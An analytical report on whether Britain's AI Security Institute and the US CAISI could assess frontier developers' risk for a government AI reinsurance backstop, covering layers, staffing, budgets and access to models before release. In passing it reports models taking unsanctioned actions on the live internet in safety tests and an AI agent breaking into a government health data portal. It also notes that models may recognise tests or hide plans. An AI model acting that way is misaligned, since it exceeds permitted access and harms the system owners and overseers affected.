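# AI safety institutes as technical assessors for a public AI reinsurance backstop

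## The proposed backstop and the public bodies that test AI models

A public AI reinsurance backstop is a proposed government commitment to pay for losses from artificial intelligence that are too large for AI companies and private insurers to bear. Governments already back private insurance for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and since 2024 several authors have proposed something similar for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A government offering this backstop would need someone to judge how likely each developer is to cause a very large loss. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the obvious candidates because they already test frontier models. They do not do this work today because neither government has created a backstop.

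### Retention, layers and backstop

An insurer accepts a premium and promises to pay a customer's losses up to a stated limit. If it has promised more than it wants to carry alone, it buys reinsurance, under which another company agrees to pay part of the claims. The parties usually divide a large risk into layers, each of which starts at a set level of loss and pays up to a set maximum. The insured firm or its own insurer bears the bottom layer, called the retention, before anyone else contributes. A government backstop covers the top layer. The government can provide it as reinsurance to insurers or as a direct indemnity to AI developers.

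Most proposals for an AI backstop borrow from the US scheme for nuclear power, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) puts that scheme's bottom layer at about $500 million and its middle layer at about $13 billion, with the government above both. The table lists the layers from top to bottom and shows how losses from two accidents of different sizes would pass through them.

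| Band of loss | Who pays | Share of a $2 billion loss | Share of a $20 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $13.5 billion | The government | Nothing | $6.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion to $13.5 billion | All nuclear operators together | $1.5 billion | $13 billion |
| First $0.5 billion | Ordinary insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

For a loss *L*, a layer that starts at *a* and pays at most *m* costs its holder the smaller of *m* and *L − a*, or nothing if *L* is below *a*. The holder's expected loss is the average annual payout, which is the sum of each possible payout multiplied by its probability. If the $20 billion accident is the only event that can reach the government's band, and we give it an invented chance of 1 in 200 a year, the government's expected loss is $6.5 billion divided by 200, or $32.5 million a year. At 1 in 1,000, it is $6.5 million. Nobody has the loss record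 needed to choose between those odds for a new technology, but the fair premium is five times as high at 1 in 200 as at 1 in 1,000.

Underwriting means deciding whether to cover a risk, at what price and on what conditions. Two old problems make this harder, adverse selection and moral hazard. Adverse selection arises because riskier firms are keener to buy cover and have reason to hide how risky they are. Moral hazard is the tendency of a firm to take less care when it no longer bears its own losses. The retention is partly meant to reduce moral hazard, since it leaves the insured firm with money at stake.

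### Why private insurers stop short of extreme losses

Underwriters normally work from a record of past claims. For frontier AI that record barely exists, as Reti and Weil (2026) point out in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, and the claims that do exist vary too much to average. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares a loss of 812 Canadian dollars from an Air Canada chatbot with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Trout and colleagues doubt that insurers can treat AI agents like other new risks, by selling a little cover, collecting data and expanding. The length of task that agents complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, so last year's claims involve older systems than the ones being insured.

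Claims that arrive together are a separate difficulty. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, so the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, they total more than $20 million once in several hundred years. If instead all 1,000 businesses run the same AI model, and the 1% is the chance of one defect that hits every one of them, the expected annual payout is still $10 million, but one year in a hundred costs $1 billion. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, account for over 80% of deployments. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five mechanisms by which AI could produce such accumulated losses across different kinds of policy.

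Potential AI liabilities also exceed what insurers will cover. CSIS cites an October 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, and finds that specialist AI policies are capped at $25 million to $50 million per insured firm. Insurers who specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential legal liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the large developers would gladly buy, and could afford, billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

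When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, registered in 2026 to sell shares to the public, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than any one insurer, and possibly all insurers together, had the capacity to cover. In the same sentence, reproduced in the National Law Review, it also questioned insurers' expertise. Anthropic added that it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and could then face large uninsured losses. Companies selling shares have strong legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, and the list of risks takes up nearly a third of the 335-page document, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The warning therefore doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is, but it does show that a large potential buyer of insurance does not expect the market to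 meet its needs.

Some experts doubt that the gap will last. CSIS reports that two insurance-law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, argued in May 2026 that fears about insurability are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will form as it did for cyber risk. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if they build shared data and standards. Many of them work for insurers or brokers, and their lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that sells AI cover, so they have an interest in a large private market. But as a rule of thumb, they consider events that cost more than $50 billion, such as a widespread bioterrorist attack, almost uninsurable by conventional private means. The dispute is mostly about how large a loss private insurers can cover,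 and therefore about the level of loss at which a backstop should start.

Capital markets could cover some of the losses in between. Reti and Weil propose catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high yield but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. They estimate that five developers could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Even $5 billion would leave most of a $20 billion loss uncovered.

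### Designs for an AI backstop

Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that taxpayers already carry the extreme risk from AI, even without a formal backstop, because no government can credibly promise to refuse relief after a disaster. A scheme agreed in advance would at least let the government collect fees and set terms. Trout concedes that the financial part of this argument fails for existential risks, since a government could not pay those claims either.

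Insurers also do damage when they stop offering cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks of 11 September 2001 caused about $150 billion in losses in today's money, including about $56 billion from loss of life and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and part of the economic drag to insurers that stopped covering terrorism, which left airlines and builders unable to meet the terms of their loans. A backstop in place before a disaster would give insurers less reason to withdraw.

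Trout wants the government to indemnify developers directly because using an insurer as an intermediary would weaken the incentives. Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including developers. Trout prefers a survey because he doubts that a government agency could estimate the risks itself. Doing so would be expensive, and the agency would struggle to learn what well-funded companies know about their own systems. He gives only small roles to the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's original name). It might estimate the efficiency factor and, if it had no conflict of interest, answer the survey alongside others. Trout assigns nobody to monitor safeguards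 between surveys, so a developer could let them slip after paying its fee.

Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes a scheme that keeps a role for private insurers. Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring losses short of catastrophe, and federal reinsurance would cover extreme events. Stetler presents the scheme as an alternative to licensing and rigid regulation, with eligibility criteria that adapt over time. Someone must write those criteria and decide which developers meet them. His summary proposes placing the scheme within existing federal structures but does not name an assessor. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in the Georgia State University Law Review, also uses the Price-Anderson Act as its model.

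*Underwriting the Agent Economy* places the backstop last among several devices, above a mutual insurer that frontier developers would own together, catastrophe bonds and a special liability regime. CSIS says the report sketches an AI scheme with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But in the report's text, $500 million and $13 billion are the figures for nuclear power, and the caption to the AI version describes its proportions as illustrative. Nobody has yet calculated how large each layer of an AI scheme should be. Trout and colleagues make the most direct suggestion about assessment of any of the proposals. Governments could give insurers summary scores from classified national-security tests of frontier models, for instance on help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, which no private evaluator could produce. Insurers would then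 price the risk. Trout and colleagues do not settle which agency would release the scores, or how an underwriter could rely on a score without seeing the test behind it.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages. An incident database would come first, because without loss data Congress would be guessing at the size of the layers. The law would define in advance which failures of a foundation model count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies that these conditions are met. CSIS does not name a certifier for AI, a role the treasury secretary fills under the US terrorism risk insurance programme. CSIS would have independent verification organisations, which are government-licensed private bodies, check developers. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea of these organisations, funded the research.

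By early October 2026 no legislature had enacted any of these designs, although the Wall Street Journal reports that some industry officials want a US backstop. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that governments have not acted because no AI event has yet hit enough insurers at once to force them to. Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, followed IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993, and the US programme followed the attacks of 2001. The Price-Anderson Act is a counterexample, since Congress passed it after insurers declined to cover nuclear plants rather than after an accident. China has come closest to acting. According to CSIS, its March 2026 guidelines call for a national risk-reserve system to support specialised insurance in AI and other priority sectors. The guidelines aim to speed up adoption of the technology and do not provide an indemnity for catastrophes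 at frontier developers.

### What an assessor would have to do

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to reduce moral hazard: deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, conditions on cover, refusal of cover, and investigation of claims. All of these tools depend on estimates of how often losses will happen, how large they will be, and how many will happen at once. For a backstop that charges developers according to their risk, this gives seven tasks.

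1. Admit or refuse a developer. The assessor decides whether a developer meets the minimum standard for cover.
2. Estimate frequency and severity. This means a probability per year and an amount of money, for each kind of disaster that the scheme covers.
3. See how losses correlate. The same model may sit inside thousands of insured businesses, and several developers may share a cloud provider or a weakness in their safeguards.
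4. Set the price, or advise whoever sets it.
5. Impose conditions, such as a security standard or a limit on what a model may do without supervision.
6. Monitor changes. A developer can release a more capable model, or alter the safeguards on an old one, in the middle of a policy year.
7. Examine losses afterwards, to establish whether the AI system caused the harm, whether the developer kept to its conditions, and what the next estimate should be.

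How much responsibility each task carries depends on the law behind the scheme. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, argues from the nuclear case that compulsory cover removes adverse selection, because safe developers cannot opt out and leave only the risky ones in the pool. But if developers legally need cover to train a frontier model, refusing it amounts to a ban. The assessor of task 1 then becomes something close to a licensing authority, with much more responsibility than if refused developers could go elsewhere.

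The assessor's work also depends on whom the government insures. Under a direct indemnity, the assessor has to judge each developer. A private insurer has already done this under reinsurance and has its own money at risk in the layer below, so the government can spend more of its effort on checking the insurer. This reduces the work in tasks 1 and 5 in particular, but does less for task 3, because an insurer with a handful of customers cannot see how a failure would spread among other insurers' customers.

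A scheme without upfront premiums needs much less assessment. The US terrorism programme gives insurers free federal reinsurance, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. Insurers pay deductibles and a share of the losses above them, and the government can later recover some of its spending through charges on policyholders. Someone still has to certify the event and check the claims, which is a version of task 7, but no one has to set federal premiums according to each building's risk. The programme has not yet paid a claim, and its current authority runs to the end of 2027.

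However, when reinsurance is free, nobody can pay less by reducing risk. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard. A fee encourages safety only if taking more care lowers it. Trout notes that the government's indemnity fee for nuclear operators was the plant's maximum power times a fixed multiplier, so once a plant was built, its operator could not reduce the fee by taking more care. A government could similarly charge AI developers by computing power or revenue, with little need for a technical assessor. All seven tasks apply only if the government wants premiums that reward safer developers.

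### AISI and CAISI

The UK government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, out of a taskforce it had formed earlier that year. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has no statute of its own and is not a regulator. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It does this mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. It also carries out and funds research. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security.

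CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023 and placed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and described it as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing AI capabilities that affect national security (especially those relevant to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons), assessing foreign AI systems, and working on guidelines and standards. In 2026 the government renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it appears in the insurance literature as CAISI.

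Set against the seven tasks, these mandates fit unevenly.

| Task | Nearest part of the present mandates | What a backstop would add |
|---|---|---|
| Admit or refuse | None; neither body licenses developers | Authority to withhold cover, with reasons that survive an appeal |
| Frequency and severity | Tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards | Yearly probabilities and sums of money |
| Correlation | Research on society-wide risks, chiefly at AISI | A record of which insured firms depend on which models |
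| Price | None | A premium, or advice on one |
| Conditions | Voluntary guidance and recommendations | Terms that bind the developer |
| Monitoring | Tests of new models by agreement | A duty on developers to report changes |
| Losses | Technical research on how models fail | Access to logs and a finding on cause |

The institutes come closest on the second task, but much is still missing. According to CSIS, AISI reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. This finding is useful for judging those models, but an underwriter would also need to know how often customers create similar circumstances, how often such actions cause damage, and how much the damage costs. Neither AISI's mission nor CAISI's requires staff to answer these questions, and neither government has asked its institute to price risk.

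Proposals to enlarge CAISI's role would mostly make it a supervisor of other assessors. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, CAISI would license the private verifiers that large frontier developers would have to hire, and its director could order an extra audit after a serious incident or a major change to a model. According to CSIS, the verifiers would check that developers comply with the law and judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate. The draft would therefore partly provide for conditions, monitoring and the examination of incidents, but it would not link them to a premium. CSIS proposes that CAISI and NIST bring together the groups that write AI risk standards and publish a common framework for underwriters to use.

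Advocates of private risk transfer see a similar role for AISI. Reti and Weil want an independent index of each developer's catastrophic risk, which would raise or lower what the developer pays to investors in its bonds. They list AISI, under its former name, among the organisations whose evaluation methods could feed the index. An industry consortium or a standards authority would combine the results into a single score.

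## Staff, budgets and skills

AISI could probably do the assessor's technical work with its current staff. CAISI has about an eighth of AISI's regular funding and would have to assign most of its staff to the same work. Both would also need insurance specialists, since neither was set up to provide that expertise.

### Budgets and headcount

AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested over 30 advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The department's research budget for the four years to March 2030 includes £240 million for AISI, an average of £60 million a year. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* gives a figure of about £66 million a year. Some of this money goes out as grants, and the AI Security Institute lists more than £15 million of them among its work.

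Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI's headcount is harder to establish. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) says that AISI has more than three times as many staff. AISI has about a hundred technical staff, which would put CAISI at roughly 30 people, but the number could be higher if Transformer also counted AISI's administrators and policy staff.

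Press comparisons of the two budgets differ mostly because of a loan. Transformer says AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, says CAISI gets about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI this year, including half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund that is spread over two years. The Associated Press counts only CAISI's annual allocation of $10 million.

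Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used an exchange rate of about $1.34 to the pound in October. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million, and £66 million is about $89 million, or 5.9 times $15 million. Both ratios are therefore correct for the budgets they compare. The Associated Press figure is the better guide to what CAISI can spend in a normal year, because the loan will run out.

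### Recruitment, pay and departures

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, but it allows exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. In 2024, AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that open competition was too slow for the people it wanted, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it then piloted "class approvals", which let AISI make a small number of appointments under these exceptions, within set limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still go through several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors the appointments, publishes the senior ones, and has since raised the number of exceptions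 AISI's department may use.

The arrangement has worked well for machine-learning researchers, even though AISI pays less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). It may suit an insurance assessor less well. Exceptions give departments specialist skills for a fixed period, but a backstop needs people who can explain, years later, why a developer got the terms it did. AISI also justified its exceptions by showing that the rest of government lacked the skills. It could not easily make that case for actuaries, since the UK has a Government Actuary's Department.

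CAISI is small, but Transformer reports that it is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who led work on model alignment at OpenAI. ABC News reports that staff have left but does not say how many. The centre has had no permanent leader since one director was dismissed within days in April 2026 and the next resigned after a few months.

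AISI's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, was director when he wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). By the end of November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September and took on a second post as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Such turnover is common in young research bodies, but it would be a weakness in an office that has to apply the same standard to every developer from year to year.

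### The skills that underwriting would add

The table sets out the main skills a risk-based backstop would use and where a government could find them.

| Skill | Use in a backstop | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and model testing | Finding out what a model can do and how its safeguards fail | Both institutes |
| Cyber security, biology and chemistry | Judging whether a model could help someone cause a disaster | Both institutes |
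| National security | Comparing a model's abilities with what real attackers want | Both institutes, with security agencies |
| Actuarial work | Turning estimates of loss into premiums and reserves | Insurers, government actuaries |
| Catastrophe modelling | Simulating how one failure leads to many claims | Reinsurers, specialist modelling firms |
| Claims handling and insurance law | Deciding whether the cover applies and how much is owed | Insurers, loss adjusters, law firms |
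| Corporate finance | Checking that a developer can pay its retention | Finance ministries, banks, rating agencies |

Catastrophe modelling is probably the hardest of these skills to add. A hurricane modeller simulates thousands of possible years, runs each storm across a map of insured buildings, and adds up the claims. An AI version would replace the storms with the institutes' knowledge of how AI models fail, and the map with a record of which businesses use which model. Hiring a modeller wouldn't supply either, so the modeller and the testers would have to build the simulation together. The testers would need to describe how often failures occur and whom they affect.

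The assessor would also need corporate finance skills, which are easier to overlook. It would have to read a developer's accounts to judge whether the developer could pay its share of a loss, because testing the model would not reveal this. Suppose a developer agrees to bear the first $500 million of any loss as its retention, but has run out of cash when a claim arrives. Either victims go unpaid or the government pays from the first dollar. A developer near bankruptcy also has less reason to be careful, because it has little left to lose.

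An institute does not have to employ all these people itself. It could borrow actuaries and lawyers from other departments and hire contractors for some of the modelling. However, someone on its own staff has to understand both AI testing and actuarial work well enough to notice when an actuary has misread a test result.

### A capacity estimate

The number of technical staff an assessor needs depends on five quantities: the number of insured developers (*D*), the major releases per developer each year (*R*), the staff-weeks to evaluate each release (*E*), the staff-weeks to review each firm annually (*A*), and the weeks one person works in a year (*W*).

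Staff needed = *D* × (*R* × *E* + *A*) ÷ *W*

Two inputs have some outside basis. Reti and Weil assume five developers in their proposal for catastrophe bonds, and Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted by Computer Weekly, equates twelve months with three generations of frontier models. The other inputs are illustrative assumptions. An evaluation takes ten people four weeks, or 40 staff-weeks. The annual review, which covers the firm's security, safeguards, incidents and management, takes four people fifteen weeks, or 60 staff-weeks. Each person works 44 weeks a year.

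The evaluations then take 5 × 3 × 40 = 600 staff-weeks and the reviews take 5 × 60 = 300. Dividing the total of 900 by 44 gives about 20 full-time staff. That is a fifth of AISI's technical workforce and around two-thirds of CAISI's, based on the rough headcounts above. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Low, central and high values | Staff at the low value | Staff at the high value |
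|---|---|---|---|
| Insured developers | 3, 5, 8 | 12 | 33 |
| Major releases per developer a year | 2, 3, 12 | 16 | 61 |
| Staff-weeks per evaluation | 10, 40, 150 | 10 | 58 |
| Staff-weeks per annual review | 20, 60, 150 | 16 | 31 |

The number of staff needed depends most on the number of releases and the staff-weeks per evaluation, which multiply each other. With both at their high values, the assessor needs about 211 people, twice AISI's technical staff. Both depend partly on policy, because the scheme's rules would determine which model changes trigger a new evaluation and how thorough it must be.

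Average figures also understate the staff needed in the busiest weeks. If all five developers released a model in the same month, five teams of ten would have to work at once. AISI would need half its technical staff for this, and CAISI would not have enough people. The estimate also leaves out investigations of large losses, which would require the same experts without warning.

AISI already does much of the testing. It has tested about 30 models, or about a dozen a year since it opened in November 2023, slightly below the 15 a year assumed here. If the backstop could use those tests with little change, AISI's extra work would mainly be the annual reviews, which need about seven people. But an assessor would have to test every insured developer to a common standard, so the extra work is likely to be greater.

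Assessors need a budget for computing as well as staff. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's finding that cheaper evaluations can underestimate what a model can do, and its warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The computing budget limits how long a model can keep trying at a task. An assessor that saved money on computing would therefore tend to rate models as safer than they are and charge too little for cover.

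### Models that change within a policy year

Insurance policies commonly last a year. If a developer releases a new model every four months, a premium based on its current model will be out of date within four months. For at least the remaining eight, the government will be covering a newer model at a price set for an older one.

The assessor could reprice after each release instead. If every evaluation takes four weeks and starts on release day, the price is out of date for 12 weeks of the year. With monthly updates it is nearly always out of date, because each result arrives as the next version comes out. Testing before release would remove the delay, but only if developers hand over their models in time.

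A scheme could also retest only after major changes and add a provisional surcharge until the result is in. This would keep the workload near the central estimate. But someone has to decide which changes are major, and the developer, which knows most about them, has a reason to call them minor. Spot-checking a sample of the updates labelled minor would give the assessor some protection, with each check taking perhaps a few staff-weeks.

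### New public money

Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the British government's October 2026 Budget allocated an additional £120 million to AISI. That would raise AISI's average annual budget by half if spread over four years, or double it if spent over two. The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents in which AI agents go rogue, so some of the expertise needed to examine losses may end up outside AISI.

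AISI's duties are growing too. At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations, and said it would publish details of new international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Two weeks earlier, Cavanaugh and Camilleri had warned against overstretching AISI's technical staff. New money meant for these jobs would leave little spare capacity for a backstop.

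The main proposal in Washington is the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise up to $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. According to Transformer, $20 million is the most the bill can authorise, because a procedural rule stops it from exceeding what the House Appropriations Committee allows. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

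According to the House Science Committee's record of its June session, Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one for $100 million and one that would have let the centre hire enough technical experts to do its work. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, the last action listed in AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million.

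The Great American AI Act draft would go further, with $100 million a year for three years. It would also let CAISI pay "critical technical experts" more than normal government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The pay provision could matter as much as the money, since a larger budget helps little if pay rules keep the right candidates away.

### Paying through a levy

A backstop could charge insured developers for the assessor's work. AISI's £60 million a year works out to about £600,000 for each of its 100 technical staff, including computing, grants and support staff. At that rate, the 20 people in the central estimate would cost £12 million a year, or about $16 million. That is more than CAISI's appropriation and four-fifths of the proposed $20 million, but split among five developers it is about $3.2 million each.

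The cost is larger relative to the premium. For the $20 billion accident in the earlier example, the fair premium at odds of 1 in 200 is $32.5 million a year, and assessment would cost half that. At 1 in 1,000, the premium falls to $6.5 million, and assessment would cost about two and a half times as much. Better pricing alone could not justify the expense at the longer odds. Assessment would have to make accidents less likely, or give the government information it wants anyway for national security, to be worth the money.

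Income from a levy would grow with the workload, particularly if developers paid for each model they submitted. A levy would also protect the assessor from annual fights over appropriations. But with only five payers, losing one would cut the income by a fifth. In a voluntary scheme, a developer unhappy with its rating could threaten to leave, which would give the assessor a financial reason to be lenient.

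Compulsory membership would remove most of that threat, as would a rule that the treasury collects the levy and gives the assessor a budget fixed for several years, regardless of what developers pay. Even then, public money would have to fund the assessor at first, because it needs trained staff and tested methods before the scheme can sell any cover.

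## Access to models before release

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. That is workable for research, since a finding about one model is useful even if another is withheld, but an insurer has to know about every model it covers. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI, and British ministers spent weeks negotiating to regain access. A backstop could make access a condition of cover, but this would work much better for an American insurer than for a British one.

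### How voluntary access works

The UK's access to unreleased models began with personal contacts. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, said the Bletchley Park summit that November produced an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute. In 2024, Computer Weekly wrote that his committee was worried by reports that AISI could not get some of them. According to Professional Security, Clark wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that withheld a model.

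AISI now receives models before deployment under voluntary agreements with the major developers, The Indian Express reports. No British law requires developers to sign an agreement or hand over a particular model. The public often cannot tell which models AISI has received. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, now the AI minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on such tests. AISI would know which models it had seen, but a private insurer sharing the risk could not tell a model that had done well from one that AISI had never tested.

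The kind of access a developer provides matters as much as whether it provides any. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations unavailable to the public, and internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and with data from classifiers, the programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The table matches these and other kinds of access to the assessor's tasks.

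| What the developer supplies | What the assessor can learn | Task it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the model through the ordinary interface | How the model behaves for customers, and how easily users get past its safeguards | Frequency, monitoring |
| A version without safeguards | The most harm the model could help with if its safeguards failed | Severity |
| Safeguard and classifier data | Which attacks the safeguards miss | Frequency, conditions |
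| Reasoning traces (the working a model writes before it answers) | Whether the model recognises a test, or plans something its answer leaves out | Frequency, losses |
| Versions from several stages of training | How quickly dangerous abilities are growing | Monitoring |
| Internal security information | How easily a thief could copy the model | Admission, conditions |
| Records of use inside the company | What unreleased models are doing, and with what permissions | Monitoring, losses |
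| Customer and hosting records | Which businesses depend on the same model | Correlation |

An assessor with access only to the ordinary interface can wrongly conclude that a model lacks a dangerous capability when safeguards are blocking it. Suppose two models refuse every request for help with a biological weapon, one because it lacks the knowledge and the other because a filter blocks its answers. They look identical through the interface, but if somebody publishes a way around the filter, only the second becomes dangerous. The insurer's expected loss depends on the chance that safeguards fail and the damage that would follow, and estimating that damage requires access to the model without safeguards.

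The length of access matters too. The staffing estimate above allowed ten people four weeks for each evaluation. Forty people might not be able to do the same work in one week, because testers who attack safeguards learn from their earlier attempts, and an AI agent can take days to finish a long task. If access comes only at launch, AISI can still find faults, but too late for the developer to fix them before release.

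### Models that outsiders do not see

Pre-release testing usually covers a model that a developer is about to sell. Companies use their best models internally for months before outsiders hear of them, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. The institute gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic's employees could freely use a successor to Mythos 5 while the government restricted Mythos 5 itself.

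An unreleased model can cause losses, so for an insurer this is more than a delay in getting information. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that Australian officials disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* lists an Australian government website among the systems that models reportedly targeted during testing. A policy that covers a developer's whole business would have to pay for such harm, even though a test just before launch would come too late to prevent it.

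An assessor would need to know when a developer starts using a new model internally, what systems the model can reach, and how the developer contains it. The assessor would not have to fully evaluate every experimental version. A developer could report each training run above an agreed size and any internal use of a model with internet access, and the assessor could decide which models to examine.

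### The loss and return of British access in 2026

The US government began to control who could use the most capable models before it turned its attention to AISI. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The White House apparently feared that the model's cyber abilities would reach the wrong people, and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The administration had not published the framework by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government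 priority access.

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. The department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). During the suspension, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with access to both models before release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

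Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations did get access, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave the European Union's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said that Anthropic had not made Mythos 5.1 available to any organisation outside the United States.

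On 24 September, Politico reported a possible explanation. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, because the companies were American and the government wanted to secure US systems first. A British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

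The official's account seems to conflict with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before OpenAI released it in early September. Both can be true if US agencies finished with Astra early enough for OpenAI to then give it to AISI. If so, the amount of testing time AISI loses depends on the length of the American review. It would lose a few days to a quick review and the whole pre-release period to one that runs past the launch.

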